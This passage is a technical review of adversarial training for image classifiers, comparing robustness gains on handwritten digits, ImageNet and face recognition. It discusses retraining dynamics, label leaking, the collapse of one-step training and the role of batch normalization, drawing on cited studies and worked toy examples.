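| | Adversarial | 20.1% | 62.6% | 99.6% |
| | Margin method | 7.9% | 61.4% | 99.8% |

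In Zhong and Deng's experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on LFW by at most 0.2 points, compared with more than eight in RobFR. They started from networks that could already recognize faces, as the StyleAT researchers later did, and this may be why they lost so little accuracy. Their attack was weaker than RobFR's, with about 12 steps at ε = 10, and the strict threshold made impersonation harder. The evidence for robustness is therefore weaker than the evidence that little accuracy was lost.

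Even this study's results can't be used to rank the domains, because its adversarial training baseline used one-step examples on digits and multi-step examples on faces. As a result, under multi-step attacks, the baseline gained 3 points on MNIST and about 94 on CASIA-WebFace at ε = 5. Comparing these gains directly would lead to the absurd conclusion that digits are a much harder case than faces.

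*AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) used the same attacks and training methods on digits and faces, though its face task was only to tell men from women. After multi-step adversarial training, PGD attacks succeeded on 6% to 81% of digits across four networks, and on about 11% of faces for each of three networks. The choice of digit network therefore made a larger difference than the change from digits to faces. After one-step adversarial training, PGD succeeded on 11% to 16% of faces and 42% to 97% of digits. A smaller perturbation budget for faces would explain this gap, since one-step training works better at small budgets.

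Other studies leave out at least one domain. *Deep Defense* (2018) compares its own method with adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not faces. *Defense-VAE* (2018) covers digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and the classification of faces by sex, but not ImageNet. No published study appears to test adversarial training on digits, ImageNet and face recognition under one protocol.

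## What happens to adversarial examples when a model is retrained on them?

An attack builds each adversarial example for one set of weights. When training changes the weights, the gradient at every picture also changes, so a new attack pushes the pixels in different directions. The old examples may stop working while new ones take their place. Adversarial training makes a network more robust only if the new examples are rarer or need larger pixel changes. The new examples stay easy to learn from throughout training on digits, but they become harder to learn from as training on photographs continues. Nobody seems to have measured this for faces.

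### A toy classifier

A small made-up example illustrates the mechanism, in the spirit of a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and 101 pixels, whose values may be negative. One strong pixel equals the label. Each of the 100 weak pixels equals 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The attacker may change every pixel by up to ε = 0.2. The classifier predicts the label from the sign of a weighted sum of the pixels.

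Suppose ordinary training gives every pixel a weight of 1. For an input labelled +1, the average score is 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11. The noise in the 100 weak pixels mostly cancels out, so the classifier gets nearly every clean input right. The attack lowers every pixel by 0.2. The strong pixel falls from 1 to 0.8 and the average weak pixel from 0.1 to −0.1, so the average score falls to 0.8 − 100 × 0.1 = −9.2, and the classifier gets the answer wrong.

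When the model is retrained on the clean and attacked inputs together, the weak pixels no longer help to tell the labels apart. For the label +1, they average 0.1 on clean inputs and −0.1 on attacked ones, or 0 overall. The strong pixel is still 1 on clean inputs and 0.8 on attacked ones, so training shifts the weight towards it. The weak pixels can keep some weight. If the strong pixel has a weight of 1 and each weak one has a small positive weight w, the average score under a new attack is 0.8 − 10w, which is positive as long as w is below 0.08. New attacks then fail on most inputs, because a change of 0.2 can't reverse the strong pixel's sign.

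Retraining doesn't help without the strong pixel. Attacked inputs labelled +1 then consist of 100 pixels that average −0.1 plus noise, exactly like clean inputs labelled −1. If a classifier answers −1 on a share q of such inputs, it is right on at most q of the inputs labelled −1, since the attacker can leave those alone, and on at most 1 − q of the inputs labelled +1. If both labels are equally common, robust accuracy can't exceed the average of q and 1 − q, which is 50%, even with more data or more rounds of retraining.

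In the version that Tsipras and colleagues studied, the strong feature is right only some of the time, for example 95%. The weak features are then worth using, because together they give over 99% clean accuracy, but a classifier that relies on them is almost always wrong under attack. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the budget is at least twice the weak features' average, any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

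$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

If the strong feature is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95), a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Handwritten digits resemble the version with a strong pixel, because rounding the pixel values undoes most of the permitted changes.

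### Training only on the newest examples

Retraining worked in the toy case because the clean inputs stayed in the training set. If the classifier is retrained on attacked inputs alone, the weak pixels average −0.1 times the label, so it gives them negative weights. The table shows the average scores for an input labelled +1, so a negative score is a wrong answer. The old adversarial example is the one that fooled the original classifier. For simplicity, the flipped weights are exactly −1.

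| Classifier | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Clean input | Old adversarial example | New adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 11 | −9.2 | −9.2 |
| Retrained on attacked inputs only | 1 | −1 | −9 | 10.8 | −29.2 |
| Strong pixel only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The flipped classifier does very well on the old adversarial example but very badly on the new one, in which the attack raises the weak pixels to an average of 0.3. Retraining on inputs like the new one makes the weights positive again, and the cycle repeats.

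Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this can go on forever. For a linear classifier, the weight on any feature whose average is no larger than ε must change sign or drop to zero in every round. If there are enough such features, the weights never settle. A stable solution exists, and it gives these features zero weight. In that solution, the attack shifts each weak feature only far enough to make its average zero, which in the toy case is 0.1 instead of the worst-case 0.2. Mixing clean and attacked inputs in equal numbers also makes the average zero, which is why the mixture worked.

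Balcan and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, with an attack budget of 64 brightness levels. In each round they attacked once and then updated the weights five times. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20%, compared with about 80% for a method that recomputed the worst case at every update. With a single update per round, the two methods did about equally well. This is expected, because attacking again after every update makes the two procedures essentially the same, though Balcan and colleagues call it surprising. One extra update per round lowered robust accuracy by about 10 points, and two extra updates lowered it by almost 20.

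The experiment used a linear classifier, which is far simpler than a deep network, but it suggests why online adversarial training generates new adversarial examples at every step. If a model keeps training on the same examples, it gets better at classifying inputs that exploit weaknesses it no longer has.

### Retraining on a fixed set

Retraining on a fixed set is the extreme case of this, because the attack runs only once, before a full course of training. Thakur and colleagues tested it with three attacks besides DeepFool, on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs. One attack adds the same pattern to every picture. Another, FGSM, takes a single step with a budget of 0.07, or about 18 levels. The third, Carlini–Wagner, runs a long search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. The table shows results after adding as many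 adversarial pictures as there were ordinary ones.

| Attack | Dataset | Success before retraining | Accuracy on old adversarial test pictures | Success of the attack after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern for all | CIFAR-10 | 82% | 91.1% | 13% |
| One pattern for all | Tiny ImageNet | 92% | 66% | 22% |
| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 90.2% | 44.7% |
| FGSM | Tiny ImageNet | 98% | 69.2% | 48.1% |
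| Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 90.8% | 99% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Tiny ImageNet | 99% | 70–71% | 99% |

The retrained networks classified the old adversarial pictures almost as well as ordinary ones, on which their accuracy was about 92% for CIFAR-10 and 72% for Tiny ImageNet. When an attack was run again on the retrained networks, its success depended on how freely it could adapt. A network can learn to ignore one pattern that appears in every picture. FGSM sets a direction for each pixel of each picture, but takes only one step. The Carlini–Wagner search repeatedly follows the retrained network's gradients, and retraining didn't stop it at all.

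On CIFAR-10, new FGSM attacks succeeded after retraining mostly for reasons other than a shortage of old examples. Cutting the number of FGSM pictures used in retraining from 50,000 to 9,000 raised the success rate of a new FGSM attack only from 44.7% to 47.8%.

Thakur and colleagues tried only one attack that doesn't need access to the network's weights, the single pattern, so their conclusion that retraining easily protects against such attacks is too strong. An attacker without the weights can also use random search, like Square Attack, or build examples on a different network. The 99% success rates are also weaker evidence against retraining than they seem, because the Carlini–Wagner attack, like DeepFool, may have made larger changes after retraining.

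### The smallest change that fools a network

Testing whether adversarial examples move further away after retraining requires measuring the smallest change that fools the model. An ordinary attack gives only an upper estimate, since it may miss a smaller change. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) solved this for a tiny MNIST network with Reluplex, a program that either finds a change below a given size that produces a chosen wrong answer or proves that none exists. By repeatedly narrowing the range of sizes, they located the smallest such change to within 0.001.

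Such proofs take so much computing that the network had only 24 units in each of its three layers, though it still classified 97% of digits correctly. The researchers tried to turn each of ten test digits into all nine other classes, which made 90 cases, for both an ordinary network and one trained with the online method of Mądry and colleagues. Reluplex finished on both networks in 35 cases. In these, adversarial training raised the average smallest change needed from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2.

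This is strong evidence that adversarial training does more than defeat known attacks, because no future attack can find a smaller change in those 35 cases. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed average changes of 0.042 and 0.18 in the same cases, only slightly above the true minimum. A good gradient attack therefore measures the gain fairly well, at least on a network this small.

However, the factor of 4.2 is probably a little high. The program finished in only 38 of 90 cases on the ordinary network, compared with 81 on the adversarially trained one, and the cases it finished on the ordinary network tended to need smaller changes. Across all 90 cases, using the smallest change found before time ran out in the unfinished ones, the averages are 0.061 for the ordinary network and 0.203 for the adversarially trained one, a factor of 3.3.

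In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the smallest change that fools the model, by 12.8% on average. Moving the boundary between two classes away from most digits can bring it closer to a few others. An average gain therefore doesn't mean every picture is safer, though ten digits are too few to tell how often training makes one less safe.

### How the examples change during online training

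In *On Robust Overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) examined how adversarial examples change during online training. They saved the network at many points during PGD training, then used each saved copy to generate adversarial versions of all the training and test pictures, which they kept as a fixed dataset. They then trained a new network from random weights on the altered training pictures, using ordinary training, and tested it on the altered test pictures.

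The fresh network's test error shows how hard the examples made at that point are to learn from. The ImageNet figures come from a reduced version with ten classes and 5,000 training images per class.

| Dataset | Budget | Error on earlier examples | Error on later examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | low | low throughout |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 3.6% | 23.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 19% | 49.0% |
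| Reduced ImageNet | 4 levels | 21.7% | 38.5% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial pictures from earlier in training were about as easy for a fresh network to learn as clean ones. This low error means that the attack alters training and test pictures according to the same learnable pattern, not that the fresh network was robust. In the toy case, a new classifier would also have no trouble with inputs that fooled the original one, because the weak pixels are still related to the label, but in the opposite direction. As training continued on photographs, the pattern became harder to learn from the training pictures alone.

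The rise coincided with adversarial overfitting, which widened the gap between robust accuracy on training and test pictures. Neither effect appeared on MNIST. When Tian and Mao changed the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the gap on CIFAR-10 and the fresh network's error rose or fell together. They present this as a correlation, so the examples could be causing the overfitting, or an overfitted network could be producing examples that are harder to learn from.

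They also measured how the attacks themselves changed. They added two different amounts of random noise, ρ and ρ′, to the same picture x, attacked both versions and compared the results:

$$\gamma_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho,\rho'}\,\big\|Q_t(x+\rho)-Q_t(x+\rho')\big\|_2^2$$

Here Q_t(x) is the adversarial example that PGD finds for x with the weights at time t, and y is the correct label. This quantity, the local dispersion, is small if an attack ends up in nearly the same place wherever it starts. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the dispersion grew during training, even though the adversarial examples moved closer to the clean pictures.

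Tian and Mao suspect that the boundaries between classes become more crooked as the network memorizes its altered training pictures. Attacks around a straight boundary all push in the same direction, as in the toy case, and one batch of old examples reveals the weakness. But two nearly identical pictures near a crooked boundary can have quite different adversarial examples, so learning one protects less against the other.

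The paper proves an upper limit on the difference between training and test loss for a fixed set of adversarial examples. This limit is lower when dispersion is lower. The proof supports the paper's account of what happens over time, but it can't explain the difference between datasets. Another term in the limit grows with ε times the square root of the number of pixel values. That product is 8.4 for MNIST and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, so this term alone would suggest that digits are the harder case.

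### Retraining on fooling images

An older experiment gave the opposite ranking, with retraining helping on ImageNet but not on MNIST. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people can't recognise but a network classifies with great confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps those that raise the network's confidence in some class. In the retraining tests, each image came from a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce regular, repeating patterns.

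"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" tests a defense in which a network is retrained with its fooling images in an extra class, and new images are then evolved against it. On MNIST, the process ran for 15 rounds, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. After the first round, the algorithm still found many new images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, and later rounds did not help. On ImageNet, a single round with 9,000 fooling images cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but only when the extra class was about seven times as large as an ordinary one.

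Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. In a further test that supports this, they showed the retrained ImageNet network 70 recognizable images of objects that people had made with the same kind of generator, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had learned to detect the generator, which protects it only against attackers who use that generator.

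The reversal is poor evidence against the usual ranking of digits and photographs because fooling images are not small changes to valid pictures. The network has to reject them instead of labeling them correctly. An ordinary adversarial example looks like a normal photograph, so the network can't just reject it. The MNIST result does fit the finding by Galloway and colleagues that even adversarially trained digit networks classify altered noise as digits with high confidence.

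### Label leaking

Training on one-step examples can fail even when the examples are always new. One way it fails is label leaking, in which a network trained on many such pictures learns to infer the correct label from the alteration. This can happen because FGSM uses the true label to decide which way to push each pixel, and does so in a single predictable step.

Kurakin and colleagues noticed label leaking when an ImageNet network trained on FGSM examples did better on attacked pictures than on clean ones. It correctly classified 88.7% of pictures that FGSM had altered by 8 levels, but only 76.6% of clean pictures. When they trained and tested instead with a one-step attack towards the least likely class, which doesn't use the true label, accuracy was 77.3% on clean pictures and 73.4% on altered ones. Leaking also disappeared with multi-step attacks, probably because their results are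 more varied.

A label counts as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. By this measure, an older MNIST network leaked at most 79 labels on 10,000 test digits, at ε = 0.3. That was too few to hide the damage the attack did, so earlier researchers had not noticed the leaking.

### The collapse of one-step training

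In one-step training, the attack follows a gradient that depends on the weights being trained. Training can therefore lower the loss on one-step examples either by making the network robust or by weakening the attack. The second can happen even when the attack doesn't use the true label.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and an attack can change it by at most 8. Brightening it to 108 would raise the loss sharply, but the loss dips slightly between 100 and 101. The gradient at 100 therefore points towards darker values, so FGSM, which takes a single step, moves the pixel to 92, where it does no harm, and misses the harmful change that is still possible at 108. An attack that first moves the pixel to a random value, such as 104, starts past the dip, where the gradient points towards brighter values, and its next step reaches 108.

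Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of distortion in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach, compared with 7% after one-step adversarial training. The gradients were larger on average after this training, but less useful for finding adversarial examples.

The table gives error rates at a budget of 16 levels, for attacks aimed at the least likely class. The random step uses half the budget.

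| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | After one-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, made on an ordinary Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Attacks made on another network normally do less damage than attacks made on the network itself, as the ordinary network shows. After one-step training, attacks made on another network do more damage, and a random first step does more harm than a first step along the gradient. Examples made against the trained network were also weaker than usual when used on ordinary networks, so training had caused the attack to produce weak examples, not just taught the network to resist strong ones.

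The same thing happens on digits. In two of the convolutional MNIST networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained, the loss achieved by the one-step attack fell from 17% and 25% of the reachable loss to about 0%. In a network without convolutional layers, which behaved more like a linear model, the attack still achieved 16%. Adding the random step to the training attack didn't solve the problem. A digit network trained that way correctly classified over 90% of the examples made with that attack, but only 18% of those made with 20-step PGD. Training with a bad attack can therefore leave a model vulnerable even on images as simple as digits, at least with a budget as large as 0.3.

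Using multi-step attacks during training makes it harder for the network to weaken its own adversarial examples, since the loss would have to be misleading at every step. Tramèr and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs less computation, ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the examples from other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network in training can't weaken them. On Inception v3, this cut the error under the most damaging attack made on a separate network from 40.8% to about 34%, but raised the error on clean images from 22.0% to about 24%.

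Multi-step attacks on the network itself still succeeded about as often as before. Examples generated from fixed networks, like the set that Thakur and colleagues used, can't reflect the weaknesses that appear as the weights change.

### Reusing old examples

A network that keeps adapting to new adversarial examples may forget the old ones. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) show this in *MemLoss* with a small network that separates two groups of points on a plane. Late in adversarial training, the boundary learned in one pass through the data suited the latest adversarial examples but misclassified some from the previous pass.

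Their remedy keeps each picture's adversarial example from the previous pass and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\beta'\cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'_{\text{old}})\big)\cdot\big(1-p_y(x'_{\text{old}})\big)$$

KL measures how much the network's class probabilities for the old adversarial example, f(x′_old), differ from those for the clean picture, f(x). The last factor is large when the network gives the correct class y a low probability, so examples it has forgotten count most. The constant β′ sets the weight of the penalty. Reusing old adversarial examples takes extra memory but doesn't require running extra attacks.

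Mahdi and colleagues added this to TRADES, which already penalizes differences between clean pictures and their newest adversarial versions. All networks were ResNet-18s, and robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack at 8 levels.

| Dataset | Clean, TRADES | Clean, with old examples | Robust, TRADES | Robust, with old examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.9% | 83.1% | 48.8% | 49.8% |
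| CIFAR-100 | 54.3% | 56.8% | 22.0% | 24.2% |
| SVHN | 90.5% | 90.1% | 49.7% | 51.6% |

The improvement is small but useful, especially on CIFAR-100, where both accuracies rose by more than two points. On CIFAR-10 the gain is about as large as the uncertainty from testing on 10,000 pictures, and at a budget of 12 levels it shrank to 0.3 points. Some of the improvement may come simply from adding a penalty, since any extra penalty for treating clean and altered pictures differently tends to increase robustness.

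Forgetting therefore seems to explain only a small part of these networks' shortfall in robust accuracy. Keeping examples from more than one earlier pass gave no further benefit, perhaps because older examples are less relevant to the current weights. The experiments did not include MNIST, ImageNet or faces.

### Faces

No published study appears to track how adversarial examples move when a face network trains on them. The nearest evidence comes from RobFR, where adversarial training raised the median change needed for dodging roughly sixfold. Like the measurements on MNIST, this shows that adversarial examples moved further from the original images, but not whether the remaining ones became more varied during training, as they did on CIFAR-10. In tests by Deb and colleagues, one-step training made ArcFace more vulnerable. That would fit a collapse of the training attack, but they did not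 check whether the attack had weakened.

Tracking the movement would be harder for verification than for classification. In an impersonation attack, the altered photograph's embedding has to be close to that of another photograph, and retraining moves both embeddings. The threshold changes too, as the tests by Kim and colleagues showed. After retraining, an old adversarial photograph could therefore fail because the operator had set a stricter threshold, even if its embedding was as close to the target's as before.

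## Do clean and adversarial images form two distributions?

A trained detector can tell clean images from adversarial ones, and training a network on a mixture of the two can leave it with almost no robustness. Researchers first attributed this to the statistics of the mixture inside the network. Later experiments suggest a conflict between classifying clean images accurately and resisting attacks. Neither explanation accounts for the difference in gains between digits and photographs, because that difference remains when training uses only adversarial images.

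The first explanation is the two-domain hypothesis, which Xie and Yuille (2019) proposed in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* after experiments on ImageNet. They suggested that clean and adversarial images produce different statistics inside a network, so one set of normalization statistics fits neither.

### Batch normalization

Each filter in a convolutional network produces a number, called an activation, at every position in a picture. Batch normalization keeps these numbers in a similar range throughout training. For each filter, it computes the mean μ and variance σ² of the activations across the whole batch of pictures, then replaces each activation x with

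$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta$$

The tiny constant c prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its other weights. At test time there may be only one picture, so the network uses averages of μ and σ² recorded during training.

Suppose a filter gives activations of 2 and 4 for two clean pictures, and 6 and 10 for two adversarial ones. The clean pair has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, and the adversarial pair has a mean of 8 and a variance of 4. All four together have a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 8.75. With γ = 1 and β = 0, normalization gives these values:

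| Picture | Activation | Normalized with its own kind | Normalized in the mixed batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, first | 2 | −1 | −1.18 |
| Clean, second | 4 | 1 | −0.51 |
| Adversarial, first | 6 | −1 | 0.17 |
| Adversarial, second | 10 | 1 | 1.52 |

The next step in most networks replaces negative numbers with zero. In the mixed batch, this filter's values for both clean pictures become zero, so later layers can no longer use the filter to tell the two pictures apart.

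### The ImageNet experiments

Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network, using 30 PGD steps and a budget of 16 levels. They tested it with 2,000-step attacks, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Training pictures | Normalization | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial | One shared set | 20.9% |
| Clean and adversarial, with adversarial logit pairing | One shared set | 23.0% |
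| Adversarial only | One set | 39.2% |
| Clean and adversarial | Separate sets, adversarial one used in the test | 38.3% |
| Clean and adversarial | Group normalization | 39.0% |

Removing the clean pictures raised robust accuracy by 18.3 points. Keeping them but giving each kind of picture its own batch normalization, an idea from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), achieved nearly all of that gain. Group normalization, which computes statistics within each picture and so never mixes the two kinds, also achieved nearly all of it. These accuracies come from targeted attacks, so they can't be compared with AutoAttack results.

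When the network with separate sets used its clean set, it classified 79.3% of clean pictures correctly, slightly more than an ordinary network. But a deployed network receives no label showing whether a picture has been altered, so it has almost no way to benefit from both sets. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) uses the clean set only during training and the adversarial set for every test picture, so the network doesn't have to choose between them.

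Mixed training also depended heavily on the strength of the training attack. When the attack used 5 steps instead of 30, mixed training's robust accuracy fell to zero, while training on adversarial images alone lost only 3.3 points. This may partly explain why Kurakin and colleagues, whose batches were half clean images, got no robustness from multi-step training in 2016.

Xie and Yuille then took the network trained only on adversarial pictures and retrained just its normalization layers on clean ones, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they instead retrained the normalization layers of an ordinary network on adversarial pictures, its robust accuracy was 0%. Filters learned from adversarial pictures thus work fairly well for both kinds, unlike those learned from clean pictures.

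Increasing depth from 152 layers to 338 also added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, compared with 0.5 points of clean accuracy in ordinary training, and robustness was still rising at 638 layers. Xie and Yuille took this as a sign that adversarial images form a more complex distribution. The result is weak evidence for two domains, because a larger network would also help with a harder task.

### Different statistics or different tasks

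The most direct evidence for the hypothesis was a plot showing that the two normalization sets had recorded clearly different means and variances. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, found a flaw in that comparison. Each set also had its own scale and shift, which change the activations that later layers receive. When Zhang and colleagues passed clean and adversarial images through the same scales and shifts, the statistics almost matched in every layer.

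They also compared adversarial changes with random noise of the same size, 16 levels, on an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise left accuracy at 86.6% and the attack reduced it to zero, yet both shifted the network's means and variances by similar amounts. An attack evidently doesn't need to shift these statistics far to be effective.

Next, they separated the statistics and the learned scales and shifts one at a time. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. Where there were two sets, they used the adversarial one for testing.

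| Statistics | Scales and shifts | Clean, ε = 8 | AutoAttack, ε = 8 | Clean, ε = 16 | AutoAttack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.1% | 7.0% | 93.7% | 0.5% |
| Separate | Separate | 82.8% | 46.2% | 61.8% | 23.1% |
| Shared | Separate | 81.9% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 23.4% |
| Separate | Shared | 85.5% | 43.0% | 55.9% | 10.6% |

Separate scales and shifts were enough to restore the robustness. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) had already reported the same result on ImageNet.

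This result is weaker evidence against the two-domain hypothesis than it seems, because a separate scale and shift can correct for bad statistics. In the example above, multiplying the mixed-batch values of the clean pictures by 2.96 and adding 2.5 turns them back into −1 and 1. Also, at ε = 8, separate statistics alone restored most of the robustness, which is hard to explain if statistics don't matter.

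Zhang and colleagues got better evidence by changing the loss. They kept everything shared between clean and adversarial images, including the normalization statistics, and added a penalty for giving a clean picture and its adversarial version different class probabilities, much as TRADES does. At ε = 16, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, as high as with separate normalization, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 68.9%. The normalization hadn't changed, so mixed statistics can't have been what prevented robustness.

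Their alternative, the two-task hypothesis, is that clean accuracy and robustness require the network to do different things with similar pictures, and that a fully shared network ends up doing what clean accuracy requires. A few separate parameters let it do both, one at a time. These parameters don't have to be in the normalization layers. Giving clean and adversarial images their own final layers raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 16.5%.

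### Transformers and networks without batch normalization

If mixed batch statistics were the cause, mixed training should work for networks that don't use them. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a budget of 4 levels, training ResNet-50s with group normalization and with layer normalization, both of which work within a single picture. Robust accuracy still dropped to almost zero by the end of training. Xie and Yuille had reported a good result for group normalization. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack, because their own attack could cause any error and so exposed weaknesses that a targeted attack had missed.

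Rebuffi and colleagues found the same problem in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that uses layer normalization. The transformer processes the patches of a picture along with an extra learned list of numbers, called the classification token. They gave the network two such tokens, one for clean pictures and one for adversarial pictures, and shared the rest of the network between them. The attack in the table is PGD with 40 steps.

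| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 82.6% | 0% |
| Adversarial pictures only | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| Both, everything shared | 82.4% | 0% |
| Both, two tokens, using the clean one | 83.6% | 0.01% |
| Both, two tokens, using the adversarial one | 77.7% | 49.9% |

The second token added only 768 parameters to a network of 86 million, yet switching tokens turned a network with no robustness into a fairly robust one. This strongly supports the two-task account. However, the robust version scored six points lower than the network trained only on adversarial pictures, so sharing the other weights did lower the score.

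Removing normalization altogether helps clean accuracy more than robustness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-50s on equal numbers of clean and adversarial ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 8 levels. Without batch normalization, clean accuracy rose from 59.3% to 74.1% and accuracy under a shortened AutoAttack rose from 6.2% to 9.4%, so the gap between them widened from 53 points to 65. The small gain in robustness is uncertain, because Rebuffi and colleagues write that removing the layers makes a network less robust to stronger attacks.

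*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) extends the idea of a shared network with a few adjustable parameters. Its convolutional network takes the perturbation budget as an input and sets its scales and shifts accordingly, which adds 4.6% to the number of weights in a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 93.9% on clean pictures and 45.2% under PGD at ε = 8, compared with 95.1% and 43.1% for two networks trained separately for those conditions. With the budget input set to zero, its accuracy at ε = 8 was only 11.7%.

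The method worked less well on Tiny ImageNet. With a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, it reached 21.8% accuracy at ε = 8, far below the 39.6% of a network trained for that budget. A few scales and shifts apparently cannot always reconcile the tasks on more varied photographs.

Transformers trained on ordinary blur and noise provide some indirect evidence. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that training on blurred ImageNet pictures raised accuracy on new blurred ones from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but barely changed accuracy on noisy ones. They also broke the network's activations into simpler features and measured how similar these were for a picture and its blurred copy. Training barely changed this similarity. A network can therefore handle altered pictures better without much change in its internal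 features, though neither blur nor random noise is an attack.

*DisCoPatch* (2025) still gives the older explanation, that batch normalization has difficulties in adversarial settings because clean and adversarial samples have distinct distributions.

### Digits, small photographs and ImageNet

Xie and Yuille noted as exceptions that mixed training had worked on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and that it also worked on ImageNet when they lowered the budget to 8 levels. They suggested that the gap between clean and adversarial images is smaller with simpler datasets and smaller budgets.

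Stronger tests cast doubt on most of these exceptions. The fully shared CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues tested looked robust at ε = 8 under 10-step PGD, with 49.8% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 7.0% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, Rebuffi and colleagues found that robustness vanished at just 4 levels. The apparent difference between small and large photographs may therefore come mostly from weak attacks. Neither group used faces or repeated the robustness test on MNIST, where mixed training could still be harmless.

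Digits and photographs differ greatly. In *UNIFY*, Tareen and Yuan (2026) trained one network on clean images from MNIST, a clothing dataset, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They gave each dataset its own batch normalization and final layer, because sharing normalization layers substantially lowered accuracy. A ResNet-34 trained this way scored 99.5% on MNIST and 67.7% on Tiny ImageNet. But a difference between datasets doesn't imply that the distance between clean and adversarial images also varies by dataset.

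Digits still do better than objects when networks train only on adversarial pictures, with no clean ones mixed in. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network this way, and it kept about 88% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 76.5 levels. The transformer that Rebuffi and colleagues trained on adversarial ImageNet pictures kept 56% when each pixel could change by up to 4 levels. So whatever makes mixed training fail can't explain that difference.

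### Detectors on photographs and faces

Xie and Yuille also cited detectors, networks trained to separate clean pictures from adversarial ones. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) built such detectors for ImageNet in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*. They made 50,000 adversarial pictures with each of four attacks, all against the same ResNet-50. A ResNet-152 trained on one attack at a time distinguished that attack's pictures from clean ones with 95% to 99% accuracy. For AlexNet, a much simpler network, accuracy was 59% to 94%. With all four attacks together, it was 98% for ResNet-152 and 72% for AlexNet.

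Ozbulak and colleagues concluded that perturbation patterns are more distinctive on ImageNet than on smaller images, where earlier researchers had judged this kind of detector ineffective. This is plausible because a larger picture gives a detector more pixels to find a faint pattern in. But Ozbulak's team trained no detectors on small images. They also report that training with fewer adversarial pictures gave inconsistent results, so earlier detectors may have failed for lack of data.

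Even a perfect detector of adversarial images would not establish the two-domain hypothesis, because the pattern it detects can have little effect on the means and variances used in batch normalization. For example, a faint checkerboard added to a photograph is easy to detect but leaves the average brightness unchanged.

A detector may also recognize only the attack it trained on. Deb and colleagues trained one to separate real faces in CASIA-WebFace from FGSM versions of them, then tested it on faces from LFW. It detected FGSM but failed on PGD, although both attacks use the same gradients and alter pixels across the face. One likely reason is that FGSM changes almost every pixel by the full budget, while PGD changes many pixels by less. Consistent with this, Ozbulak and colleagues found that attacks using only the sign of the gradient were the easiest to detect.

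One response is to treat every attack as a separate domain. *Towards Defending Multiple $\ell_p$-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020) does this by normalizing each type of perturbation separately. This fits the failure on PGD faces, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful, because any new attack could require another domain.

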